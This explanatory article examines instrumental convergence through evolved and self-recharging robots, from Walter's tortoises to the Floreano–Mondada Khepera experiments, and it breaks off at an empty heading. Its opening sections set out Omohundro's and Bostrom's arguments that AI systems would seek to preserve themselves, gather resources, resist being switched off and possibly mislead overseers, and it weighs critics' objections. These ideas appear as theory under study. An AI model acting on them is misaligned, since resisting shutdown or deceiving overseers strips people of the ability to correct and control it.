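# Self-Preservation, Resource Seeking and Deception in Evolved Robots and Artificial Life

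## What is the claim, and why look at evolved machines?

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot controllers or bodies by repeated selection, copying and mutation. In the 1990s, Floreano and Mondada used this method on a wheeled robot 55 mm across in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*. After 240 generations the robot drove back to its charger shortly before its battery ran out, although charging earned no points and nobody had programmed the trip.

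Related results come from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as reproduction and evolution in software, robots or chemistry. Some simulated creatures and self-copying programs forage, compete for memory or mislead rivals without being programmed to. Others sacrifice themselves or never evolve such behaviors. Both kinds of result bear on instrumental convergence, a claim from the theory of artificial intelligence that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

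### The claim

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. GreaterWrong's reference entry *Instrumental convergence* uses plane tickets to warn against a common mistake, which is to assume that people who all do something must have an urge to do it. Everyone on a plane bought a ticket, but wanting to get somewhere is enough to explain why.

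The argument goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection and acquiring resources. His stock example is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so if its only goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that more space, time, matter and free energy also help with almost any goal, and that a chess robot has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He added that the argument applies however the system is built, including by genetic algorithms, a standard form of evolution in software.

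The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals and situations: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Deception is on neither man's list, but the same reasoning extends to it, since misleading a rival or an overseer can serve many ends.

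Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, whether or not it values its own existence, because it can often help bring the goal about if it is still around later. He limits the argument to such goals, and notes that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one particular copy. He adds that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get and use them, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything within reach.

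The GreaterWrong entry adds the stricter condition that a strategy must beat the alternatives, not just doing nothing. A $20,000 ticket will get you to San Francisco, but it's a bad choice if a $400 ticket will too. Likewise, a robot's detour to a charger is worthwhile only if it beats carrying on with the job until the battery dies, and whether it does depends on the job.

Philosophers still dispute the thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, that certain things would help agents reach their goals and that agents would actually pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He mainly disputes a much stronger version of the thesis, that AI systems would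 seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds the leading arguments for it inadequate. In a formal analysis, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much without knowledge of an agent's final goals.

Thorstad's split raises the question of what makes an agent do something that would help it reach its goal. Bostrom's answer is intelligence, by which he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The more of it an agent has, the more likely it is to notice that survival serves its goal. The small networks that steer most evolved robots have little or none of this skill. If such robots recharge or forage anyway, the cause is selection rather than the reasoning Bostrom describes.

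That makes evolved machines a fairly direct test of one half of the thesis, that survival and resources help with many different ends. An experimenter can write the end down as a formula, see which behaviours evolve, then change the formula and run the experiment again. The results are much weaker evidence about the other half, which concerns what a system that plans would do.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

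*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the usual procedure in evolutionary robotics as follows.

1. A computer generates a population of genomes, typically 80 or 100 strings of random values. The values set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network. This network is the controller, the program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions such as wheel speeds.
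2. Each controller drives a robot, real or simulated, for a limited time. In the first generation the behaviour is random.
3. A formula turns what the robot did into a score.
4. The computer copies the genomes with the highest scores, or gives them more copies than the rest.
5. It pairs the copies, swaps stretches of genome between partners (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation).
6. The new genomes go back to step 2, often for a hundred generations or more.

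In the simplest version, which Floreano and Mondada used, the connection strengths stay fixed for the whole of a robot's life. No individual robot learns, so the robots improve only because the genomes in the population change from one generation to the next. Engineers still use the method, and *Can nature's own design process help the next big AI leap?* (Jensen, 2025) reports on a new textbook about it.

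The formula in step 3 is the fitness function. For a preliminary experiment, in which the robot had to drive around a narrow looping corridor, Floreano and Mondada wrote

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. All three run from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second straight driving, the third distance from walls. Because the factors multiply, a robot that does very badly on one of them scores close to nothing, however well it does on the others. The computer calculates Φ at every time step and averages it over the robot's life.

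This formula doesn't refer to front or back, and the robot is round, with wheels that turn both ways. But six of its eight sensors are on one side, and the best robots in every population evolved to drive with that side forward. Robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners they couldn't detect, so their genomes soon disappeared. Driving with most sensors in front spread because it helped robots do what the formula rewarded.

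Some experiments use no formula to score fitness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, compares a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses, and contrasts it with evolution in nature, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Digital organisms can evolve in this second way. They are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that survive and reproduce persist. This is called implicit selection here.

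Robots can evolve this way too. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe an algorithm called mEDEA in which robots wander about an arena and broadcast their genomes over a short distance. When a robot's fixed lifetime ends, it picks one of the genomes it has received at random, mutates it, and starts a new life under its control. Nobody judges any robot's performance. Even so, genomes that make robots move around a lot come to dominate, because a robot that stands still meets few others. One can say which genomes were successful only afterwards, by counting copies. (Haasdijk and colleagues also use the phrase "implicit fitness function", for something different: a formula that scores the result of a behaviour and leaves the manner open. That is still a score.)

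They also note that doing a task well and staying alive can either go together or conflict, which matters for the cases where self-preservation fails to evolve. A robot that concentrates on its task may let its battery run flat, and selection for the task alone may then favour what they call "self-destructive" behaviour.

### Three origins of a self-preserving behaviour

Bostrom remarks that it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury or predators, since it would have evolved. He says an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. This is a problem for using evolved machines as evidence. Evolution works through survival and reproduction, so a machine may protect itself only because it evolved, in which case it tells us little about agents with other goals. We therefore need to ask where the behaviour came from in each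 case.

An imaginary robot sweeps floors, with a battery that lasts two hours and a charging dock in the corner. An observer sees it stop sweeping, drive to the dock, charge and go back to work. This behavior would look the same from outside under each of the three histories below.

In one robot, a programmer built in the behaviour by writing a rule: when the battery falls below 20%, go to the dock. The robot's behaviour is evidence about the foresight of engineers, because it was the programmer who reasoned from the goal of clean floors to the need for power.

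In another, the engineers evolved the controller, and after eight hours they copied the controllers of whichever robots were still running, without considering dust. This selected for charging directly, because survival was the test. We would expect robots to evolve to charge under this rule, given enough generations and a dock they could find, and the result isn't evidence about whether other goals lead to survival. The same is true of nearly everything that persists under implicit selection, where survival and reproduction are the only test.

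In the last history, the engineers scored each robot only by the dust it collected in eight hours, with no credit for charging or for lasting the day. Robots that never charged stopped after two hours. Robots that charged kept sweeping and collected more dust, so their genomes spread. Only this history resembles what instrumental convergence predicts, because charging is a survival behaviour that evolved as a means to a goal other than survival.

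Selecting robots for survival and selecting them for collecting dust can have similar effects. When points accumulate over time, a robot that works longer nearly always earns more of them, so the score rewards survival even though survival isn't part of the formula. The two rules still differ on a robot that parks on the dock all day, which would get a perfect score for survival but collect no dust.

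A single experiment with dust also can't show convergence, which is a claim about many goals. The engineers would have to score the robots on something else, such as parcels moved or floor area mapped, and find that charging evolved again. They should also be able to change the score so that charging no longer evolves. If only the first ten minutes count, charging has no use because the battery lasts two hours. If the robot scores only by delivering a parcel so far away that it can't get back to the charger, the best controller may be one that drives out, delivers the parcel and runs out of power there.

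### Selection and planning

An evolutionary algorithm tries controllers and keeps those that happened to do well, without predicting at any step how they will perform. A planner, by contrast, predicts what an action would lead to, so it can reject a bad option without trying it.

Design and selection can produce very similar things. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona with a termite colony that closely resembles it. Gaudí planned the church in advance, but no termite planned the colony.

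So a behaviour's usefulness doesn't show whether the machine represents what the behaviour is for. Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives examples that differ in this respect. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody shaped it to, and has no aim of its own. A thermostat senses a temperature and corrects it. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented inside it. A chess program searches through possible moves and evaluates them. Evolution could in principle produce a controller anywhere along this range, but a network with a handful of neurons is probably much closer to the thermostat than to the chess program, even if it has some memory of where it has been.

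If a lamp had always stood over the dock while the sweeping robot's ancestors were evolving, a controller that headed for the light when the battery ran low would have done very well. If somebody then moved the lamp to the opposite corner, a system that represented charging as its reason for going to the light would have grounds to look elsewhere once it found no dock. The evolved controller might simply drive to the lamp and stay there until the battery was empty. Charging helped the robot collect dust, but the robot need not have had any internal representation of dust or charging.

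Biologists know this pattern well from animals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection can't adjust an animal's behaviour to its present situation. For example, people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins don't start to find lettuce delicious, because their taste buds are adapted to their ancestors' conditions.

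A learning system can also arrive at a convergent strategy without planning. The GreaterWrong entry describes a hypothetical case in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better at its task, and training reinforces whatever behaviour went along with the increase. The system could end up acting much like one that seeks computing power, without understanding why more power helps.

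No amount of selection removes one difference between evolved robots and the AI systems Omohundro described. He pointed out in his talk that evolution puts pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that examines its own structure could consider every weakness it can think of. His chess robot might therefore resist an off switch that nobody had ever pressed. An evolved robot could come to avoid the switch because it turns robots off only if people had switched off some of its ancestors and the ones that avoided this had left more copies.

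## How do robots that were built to feed themselves behave?

Robots designed to recharge themselves predate evolutionary robotics by about forty years. They are a useful comparison with evolved robots because they show how much machinery self-maintenance needs when designers build it in.

### Walter's tortoises

By the end of 1949 the physiologist Grey Walter, with help from his wife Vivian, had built two small robots at home in Bristol. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Each had a motor-driven front wheel that could steer, a photocell that always pointed in the same direction as the wheel, and a control circuit with two valves (vacuum tubes).

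*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) uses Walter's unpublished notes to explain the circuit. The photocell's signal passes through two valves in turn, and each amplifies it. Each valve also works a relay, a switch that sends current to the motors. Together the two relays give four patterns of behaviour.

| Conditions | Steering motor | Drive motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Full speed | Half speed | Wanders in loops while the photocell sweeps the room |
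| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | Heads for the light |
| Very bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Veers away |
| Shell touches something | Alternates about once a second | Alternates about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils until it is clear |

A moderate light trips one relay only after both valves have amplified the signal. A very bright light trips the other relay after the first valve alone, which makes the tortoise turn away.

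Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger inside a hutch. When a robot tortoise had a fresh battery, the lamp was bright enough to repel it. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the lamp no longer made the tortoise turn away and it drove into the hutch. The charger held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again and it left. The circuit had no battery gauge and no rule about charging. Holland calls the loss of amplification a quirk of the circuit, and Walter used it by putting the lamp next to the charger.

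Holland found no record that a tortoise ever completed the whole planned recharging cycle, and Walter wrote that most of them, if left alone, would run out of power on the way to the hutch. The BBC filmed Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement hutch.

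*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a guide to the circuit, adds that neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the effect, although finer adjustment might produce it. The guide also reprints part of a 1951 article with another explanation, that a weak battery may fail to run the steering motor. Photographs show Elsie driving into the lit hutch, but they don't establish that a low battery was the reason.

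Walter was surprised by how the tortoise behaved in front of a mirror, which had nothing to do with its need for power. He had wired a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was running. When the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, the circuit stopped the motor and the lamp went out. With the light gone, the motor started and the lamp lit again, so the tortoise flickered and jigged at its own reflection. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition.

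A typescript from Walter's institute describes the two tortoises jostling to get into the hutch as "a ruthless competition" for nourishment. Holland doubts this account. The tortoises carried lit candles so that a camera could record their paths. The candles were bright enough to attract the tortoises, so the light probably caused at least part of the interaction.

The Johns Hopkins Beast did more with similarly simple parts. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built it in the early 1960s. It had no computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Beast*. Transistor circuits processed signals from its photocells. When its power ran low, it searched for black wall outlets.

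*Hopkins Beast* (Moravec, 1998) shows two early versions plugged into a wall. They travelled the hallways by sonar and found sockets by feeling along the walls. The engineers later added the photocell circuit to let the larger one spot outlets from a distance. According to a letter reprinted in *Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (with Vision)*, programming meant plugging cables into patch boards. So the engineers specified both the search for power and how the robots did it. Even so, a 1964 magazine article reprinted in *Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (Pre-Vision)* called the machine "a creature of moods".

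### Working for power

The tortoises and the Beast had no task beyond moving around and staying charged. In the 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels and his colleagues in Brussels built small robots, partly out of Lego, that had to work for their electricity. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* describes an arena where a charging station shares its power supply with lamps inside several boxes. When a robot knocks against a box, the lamp dims, leaving more power for charging. The page calls this a working task "paid in energy".

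The lamps recover after a while, so the robots have to keep knocking. In a text for the 1995 festival Ars Electronica, the robots' makers explain that there isn't enough power to recharge when every lamp is at full strength. They also set up the experiment so that one robot could not survive alone.

The programmers wrote separate modules, such as one for steering by light and one for standing still at the charger. All the modules run at once, and the robot adds up their effects on the motors, so nobody scripted the exact path between the boxes and the charger. But the programmers did supply the responses that bring a robot to the charger and keep it there, and they also imposed the need for a second robot, so neither counts as a discovery.

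David McFarland, an animal behaviour researcher who collaborated with Steels, worked with Emmet Spier to analyse how such robots manage work and energy. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), they call the repeating sequence of work, finding fuel and refuelling a "basic cycle". A robot can keep going only if each cycle brings in as much energy as the robot uses, and if it always has enough left to reach the next refuelling.

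Suppose that the imaginary sweeping robot's two-hour battery holds 60 watt-hours, that the robot uses 30 watts whenever it moves, and that it stops work when 20% of the charge is left. Finding the dock takes 12 minutes on average and never more than 24. The dock normally charges the battery at 60 watts, but lamps like the ones in Brussels can halve that rate.

| Situation | Sweeping | Knocking lamps | Finding the dock | Charging | Share of time spent sweeping |
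|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supply | 96 min | 0 | 12 min | 54 min | 59% |
| Half supply, lamps left alone | 96 min | 0 | 12 min | 108 min | 44% |
| Half supply, lamps knocked first | 84 min | 12 min | 12 min | 54 min | 52% |

Knocking the lamps is worthwhile here if they stay dim while the robot charges. It brings in no dust, but it shortens charging by more time than it takes. If knocking took 24 minutes, the robot would gain nothing, and if it took longer, the robot would do worse than if it had left the lamps alone.

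The charge level at which the robot returns to the dock also matters. With the full supply, a robot that went back at half charge would spend only 56% of its time sweeping, because it would have to look for the dock more often. One that waited until 10% was left would sweep for another 12 minutes per cycle, but it would run out of power whenever the search took longer than average.

A robot with a fixed threshold also starts seeking the charger at the same energy level wherever it is. McFarland and Spier studied a rule that combines the energy deficit with the strength of a cue, such as how bright the charger's light appears. A robot that multiplies the two may recharge at 60% when it passes close to the charger, but keep working at a lower charge when the charger is far away. The "opportunism" in their paper's title refers to this behaviour.

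### Robots that digest

The robots described so far all ran on electricity that people supplied. A group at the University of the West of England in Bristol wanted robots that could find their own food and get energy from it, and chose slugs as the first food. *Towards True Robot Autonomy* sets out the plan for this system, called SlugBot. One or more robots with 1.5-metre arms would pick slugs off wheat fields at night and take them to a stationary digester. Gas from the digester would run a fuel cell, which would charge the robots.

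By May 2001 the prototype could detect slugs under red light, tell them from stones by their shape, and "almost collect" them. The test slug was plastic. The robot couldn't bring food home because it couldn't navigate. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* calls the project "ultimately unsuccessful".

The group then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which carried eight of these cells with one dead fly in each. Each cell produced about 20 microwatts, so the eight together produced roughly 160, about 1/125,000 of the power used by the lamp in Walter's hutch.

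EcoBot-II's power supply was too weak to run its motors continuously, so capacitors stored the charge until it reached a set level and then released it. The robot rolled a centimetre or two towards a light, measured the temperature, sent the reading by radio and stood still until the capacitors had refilled. Melhuish and colleagues call this "pulsed behaviour". They expect more advanced robots to have to choose when to wait, but EcoBot-II made no such choice and moved whenever its capacitors were full.

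Melhuish and colleagues sum up the robot's performance as a move of about 2 cm roughly every 14 minutes for 12 days. That would add up to nearly 25 metres, but they also report that in long runs the robot covered an average of only 2 metres in 11 days, moving about once every hour and three-quarters. In shorter runs on fresh flies, it moved about every nine minutes, so the pace probably fell as the food ran out. Over a long run, the robot got about 9.5 joules of useful energy from flies that contained 701 joules.

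EcoBot-II steered towards the light without help, but it could neither catch food nor get rid of waste. People loaded the flies, moistened the electrodes daily for about the first five days and added rainwater to the cells.

*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. It ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure required human help. The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls it the first self-sustainable robot of this kind, which seems generous because it ran for only a week and its makers provided the food. Ieropoulos, quoted in Scientific American, attributed the robot's behaviour to its design, saying that it "performs the task we design it to do".

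### Machines that take in parts

Engineers at Columbia University have extended the idea of feeding to cover body parts as well as energy. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes machines that grow by absorbing pieces of other machines. The basic piece is the Truss Link, a battery-powered bar that stretches from 28 to 43 cm and has magnetic connectors at its ends. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

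In the main demonstration, six bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These then combined into a flat, diamond-like shape with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

An operator controlled all the physical experiments from a keyboard by sending commands to individual bars or starting pre-written movements. The operator made 37 attempts to fold the flat shape into a tetrahedron while the team adjusted such things as the position of an obstacle, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a finished robot lifted flat pieces into place to help form a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts once the team had settled on a set-up.

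Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each in which the bars' motors received random commands, with no operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs, helped by starting positions chosen to match the physical experiment. A triangle and a star were present together in only 9.2% of runs, so most of the diamonds must have formed by a different route from the operator's.

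No tetrahedron formed by chance. Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs would have produced one, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even if they acted at random. The operator's eventual success is weak evidence for this claim, because the operator was aiming for a tetrahedron and learning from each failure.

The designers also programmed the bars to respond to low battery in the opposite way to the one Walter planned for his tortoises. When a bar's power falls below a critical level, the bar contracts and lets go of its neighbours. The larger robot can then replace it, as one did in a demonstration after latching on to a spare. This response preserves the larger robot by discarding its parts, and Wyder and colleagues compare it to apoptosis, the programmed death of cells in an animal's body.

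### What the designers supplied

A robot can maintain itself with a tiny control system. Walter's design used two valves, a photocell and a well-placed lamp, though it may never have worked fully. The Beast recharged itself without a computer. Neither machine needed an internal representation of its own survival, which makes it more plausible that such behaviour could evolve in a small neural network.

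These machines can't show that it would, because in each case the designers chose which resource the robot should get and supplied both the resource and the means of getting it. Much the same is true of learning agents that are rewarded for keeping their internal state in balance, except that the designer specifies the reward and the agent learns the movements.

The machines also do not show self-maintenance arising as a means to another goal, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. The tortoises and the Beast had no other task for charging to serve. The Brussels robots did have a task, knocking the lamps, but they did it to get power. EcoBot-II had a separate task, reporting the temperature, but people fed it by hand.

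## Will a robot evolve to recharge when recharging earns nothing?

Walter's tortoises and the Hopkins Beast sought electrical power because people had designed their circuits to do so. Floreano and Mondada, working in Lausanne, let selection determine whether their robots used a charger. How strongly their result supports instrumental convergence depends on how they calculated the score and what they put in the arena.

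### The robot and its arena

The robot was a Khepera, a research machine that weighs 70 g and stands 30 mm high. Its eight infrared proximity sensors could detect a wall 4 or 5 cm away, and two of them also measured the light in the room. For this experiment it also had a sensor underneath that distinguished black floor from grey, and a simulated gauge that showed the battery level.

The arena measured 40 by 45 cm. The experimenters painted one corner black out to a radius of about 8 cm, covering roughly 3% of the floor, and put a tower of 15 small lamps over it. The room was otherwise dark. The black patch stood in for a charger that they were still building.

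The experiment used a simulated battery. A full charge lasted 50 controller steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch refilled it instantly. Khepera's real battery runs for about 40 minutes and then takes 30 minutes to recharge. The experiment took ten days with the simulated battery, and the researchers estimated that it would have taken six years with the real one.

A robot's life ended when its battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first. Floreano and Keller point out that a robot had to return to the charger at least twice to last all 150 steps.

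The controller had twelve inputs, one for each sensor reading. These fed five hidden units, which set the speed of each wheel. The hidden units also fed back into themselves and one another, so the robot's response could depend on what had happened a moment earlier. Each genome was a list of 102 numbers that set the connection strengths and the units' thresholds. The same physical robot ran the 100 genomes in each generation one at a time, driving at random for five seconds between them.

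### How the score was added up

At each step a robot earned

Φ = V (1 − i)

This is the formula from the corridor experiment without the factor for driving straight. V is again wheel speed, and i is the strongest proximity reading. The computer didn't count steps on the black patch, although those steps would have earned almost nothing anyway because the corner walls were so close. It added up the points from a robot's whole life and divided the sum by 150.

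The formula does not include the battery, the light or the charger. Floreano and Mondada note that a robot could do reasonably well by spinning on the spot, far from the walls. But a robot that did this away from the charger would stop after 50 steps. Even if it earned a perfect 1 at every step, it would finish with 50/150, or a third.

The following figures are an illustration, not data. Suppose that every robot earns 0.6 for each step it spends off the charger.

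| Robot | Steps lived | Steps that earn points | Sum divided by 150 | Sum divided by steps lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recharges | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Recharges, with 6 steps on the charger | 150 | 144 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Stays on the charger | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the experimenters' rule, recharging nearly triples the score. A robot that recharges could drive so badly that it earned only 0.21 per step and still outscore one that doesn't. If the computer had instead divided each sum by the number of steps the robot lived, recharging would have lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.576. The formula for a single step is the same in both cases, so the advantage of recharging comes from the extra steps on which a longer-lived robot can collect points.

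The summary of the 1996 paper acknowledges that variable life length gave an advantage to robots that found the charger and learned to use it. In the corridor experiment, every robot had lived for exactly 80 steps, so no behaviour could extend its life. Floreano and Mondada's later review of their work, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, attributes the difference between the two experiments mainly to the environment rather than the fitness function. The formula hardly changed, but with a battery, a robot's lifespan depended on its behaviour, so the same kind of sum also rewarded staying alive.

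It didn't reward survival itself, though. The robot in the last row of the table lives as long as any robot can and scores zero.

### What evolved

Scores rose throughout the 240 generations. The best robots lived longer as evolution went on, and in roughly the last 90 generations they also spent less time on the charger. We would expect this if charging evolved as a means of earning points, because robots earned none while they stayed on the charger longer than they needed to.

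Floreano and Mondada then studied the best robot of the last generation. It drove around the arena at nearly full speed, turned when it met a wall, and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for about five steps. In later accounts, the same researchers put the margin at one to three steps. The robot stayed on the black patch only long enough to turn round and leave.

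A robot that drives around such a small arena will sometimes cross the charger by chance. To test whether battery level mattered, the experimenters started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, once from each with a full battery and once with at most six steps left. The robot avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was nearly empty. Since the starting places were the same, this is good evidence that the robot's response to the charger depended on its battery level.

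From a few starting positions, the robot missed the charger on its first approach, usually by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm. It could reach the charger from those same positions if it was already moving when it got to them, because of the feedback among the hidden units.

### What the robot was responding to

When the experimenters switched the lamps off, the robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, but it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle. The experimenters took this to be a search for the light. Eighteen steps use about a third of a full battery, which suggests that the robot normally began to head back to recharge when it had about that much charge left.

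One of the five hidden units seemed to be involved in this. Its activity stayed low while the robot was driving normally, then rose as the battery ran down until the robot reached the charger. When the experimenters held the feedback signals constant and placed the robot at points all over the arena, the same unit's activity varied with the robot's position and heading. They compare this to place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular spot, though they stress that the two are similar only in function.

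They conclude that the robot had an internal map that reflected "the goals defined by the robot itself". The measurements are better evidence for the map than for the goals. The unit carried information about the robot's location, and its activity rose as the battery ran down, but a unit can do both without representing charging as a goal.

*Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* describes two further tests. In one, Floreano moved the lamps to another corner and left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the lit corner and stayed near it until its battery was empty. In the other, he left the lamps in place but turned off recharging. The robot drove to the black patch and moved about on it until it ran out of power.

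The robot made wider loops in the wrong corner than on the black patch, so the floor reading did affect its behavior. Floreano thinks it was probably looking for the black surface. A planner might have left the spot and tried somewhere else. The robot didn't do this in either test, but that isn't strong evidence that it couldn't. The test without recharging began with an almost empty battery, so even a planner would have had very little time to look elsewhere.

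### Moving the light and adding obstacles

A robot with fixed connections couldn't adjust to a moved lamp, but the population could adapt by evolving further. Floreano moved the light to each of the other three corners and let the genomes of generation 240 continue evolving. Within about 20 generations, the best robots performed as well as the best had in the original layout. They recovered fastest when the light was diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano suggests this was because mutation could reverse the robot's direction by changing only a few connections, whereas the other two corners required changing several.

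Floreano then returned one of these populations to the original layout. The best robots did well almost at once, so the old behaviour had not disappeared, but the population's average failed to improve over another 30 generations. He attributed this to the genomes having become too similar for selection to have much effect. The robots could therefore adapt to a changing arena only while the population stayed varied.

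Obstacles were a more serious problem. Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in the arena from the start of a new run, and the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. They then tried adding obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach it from only a few starting positions.

In the arena with obstacles, a robot that reached the charger would still have gained another 50 steps in which to score, but evolution failed to produce a controller that could recharge reliably. So it isn't enough for survival to be useful. Mutation also has to produce controllers that survive a little better, and then ones that improve on those.

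The experimenters did repeat the result without obstacles, starting from different genomes and reaching similar performance in 150 generations. It is hard to know how often such experiments succeed, because most attempts that failed to produce a working controller have probably gone unpublished, as Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) remark in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, a survey of work with real robots. This is partly why Floreano and Mondada's account of their trouble with obstacles is useful.

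### Staying charged without watching the battery

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth repeated the experiment in simulation with the same network, battery and score. He varied the noise, which included random errors in the sensor readings and the robot's position, and random changes to the arena between trials. Some populations evolved with a lot of noise and others with very little. Both groups produced robots that recharged repeatedly, and the best robots from each scored equally well. In the normal arena, their paths looked much the same.

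The similarity disappeared when Seth changed the arena and tested six robots from each condition. When he removed the light, the robots that had evolved with noise began to circle, much as the real one had in Lausanne. When he removed the black patch, they went to where it had been and searched the area. The robots that had evolved with little noise carried on as before in both tests. They had evolved only to drive straight and turn at walls, which was enough to take them across the charger every so often in a small, predictable arena. Their hidden units responded mainly to the proximity sensors and much less to the light or the battery.

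Paths that crossed the charger may well have spread because they kept robots running, so even this counts as recharging that evolved as a means. But these robots had no separate response to low power. An observer who knew only how long they lived, or how often they recharged, might easily have thought they did. The original experiment's comparison of full and empty batteries is therefore especially important.

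The controllers that evolved the simple strategy in low-noise simulations also didn't work properly on real Kheperas, while those from noisy simulations did. Seth suggests that enough noise makes the simple strategy unworkable, so the more complex one evolves instead. This would help explain why a real robot, with worn parts and unreliable sensors, evolved to use its battery gauge.

Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, made the task harder, again in simulation. They removed the floor sensor and moved the charger and its light to a random place for each trial. Charging now took time. A full battery lasted 285 steps and took 100 steps to refill. The robot scored for forward speed only while away from the charger, so it earned nothing while refilling.

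They compared several kinds of controller, with at least ten runs of each. In some controllers, the network controlled the robot's movements directly. In others, it acted as a supervisor, choosing from moment to moment among four previously evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping, and sweeping the area.

The supervisors scored about 3,200 in the first generation by driving around until the battery was flat. After 250 generations, the best supervisor design averaged 6,442. Its robots explored until they were dangerously low on energy, drove to the light and stayed there until the battery was full. Most of the direct controllers evolved a cruder strategy of staying near the charger and wandering into it at random. Yet one of the direct designs averaged 6,044, only about 6% less than the best supervisor design.

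Godzik and colleagues then tested the robots in new conditions without evolving them further. When charging was half as fast, robots with the best supervisor design still stayed until they were fully charged, while the direct controllers never stopped to charge, and many of them ran out of power. In an arena three times as large, the supervisors explored too far and failed to turn back in time, and the best design lost about an eighth of its score. The direct controllers that had averaged 6,044 lost only a few per cent, because they had never gone far from the charger.

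Godzik and colleagues also got better results with obstacles. Controllers that had evolved in an empty arena couldn't reach the charger when obstacles blocked the way, but robots that evolved with obstacles from the start did nearly as well as the others had in the empty arena. The failure in Lausanne therefore doesn't show that obstacles rule out this kind of evolution. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two experiments were different in so many ways.

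We also can't tell why a robot evolved to use its battery level from its behaviour alone, without knowing how it was scored. In *Embodied anticipation for swift re-adaptation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke (2009) selected directly for survival by scoring simulated Kheperas at each step for having energy left. The arena had two identical lights, with an invisible charger under one of them. The researchers then took the best robot and fixed its energy level at various values. At low levels it mostly made large loops from one light to the other, and at high levels it mostly circled a single light. Its behaviour changed with energy much as it did in the Lausanne experiment, but here the score measured survival.

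### Did the robot set its own goal?

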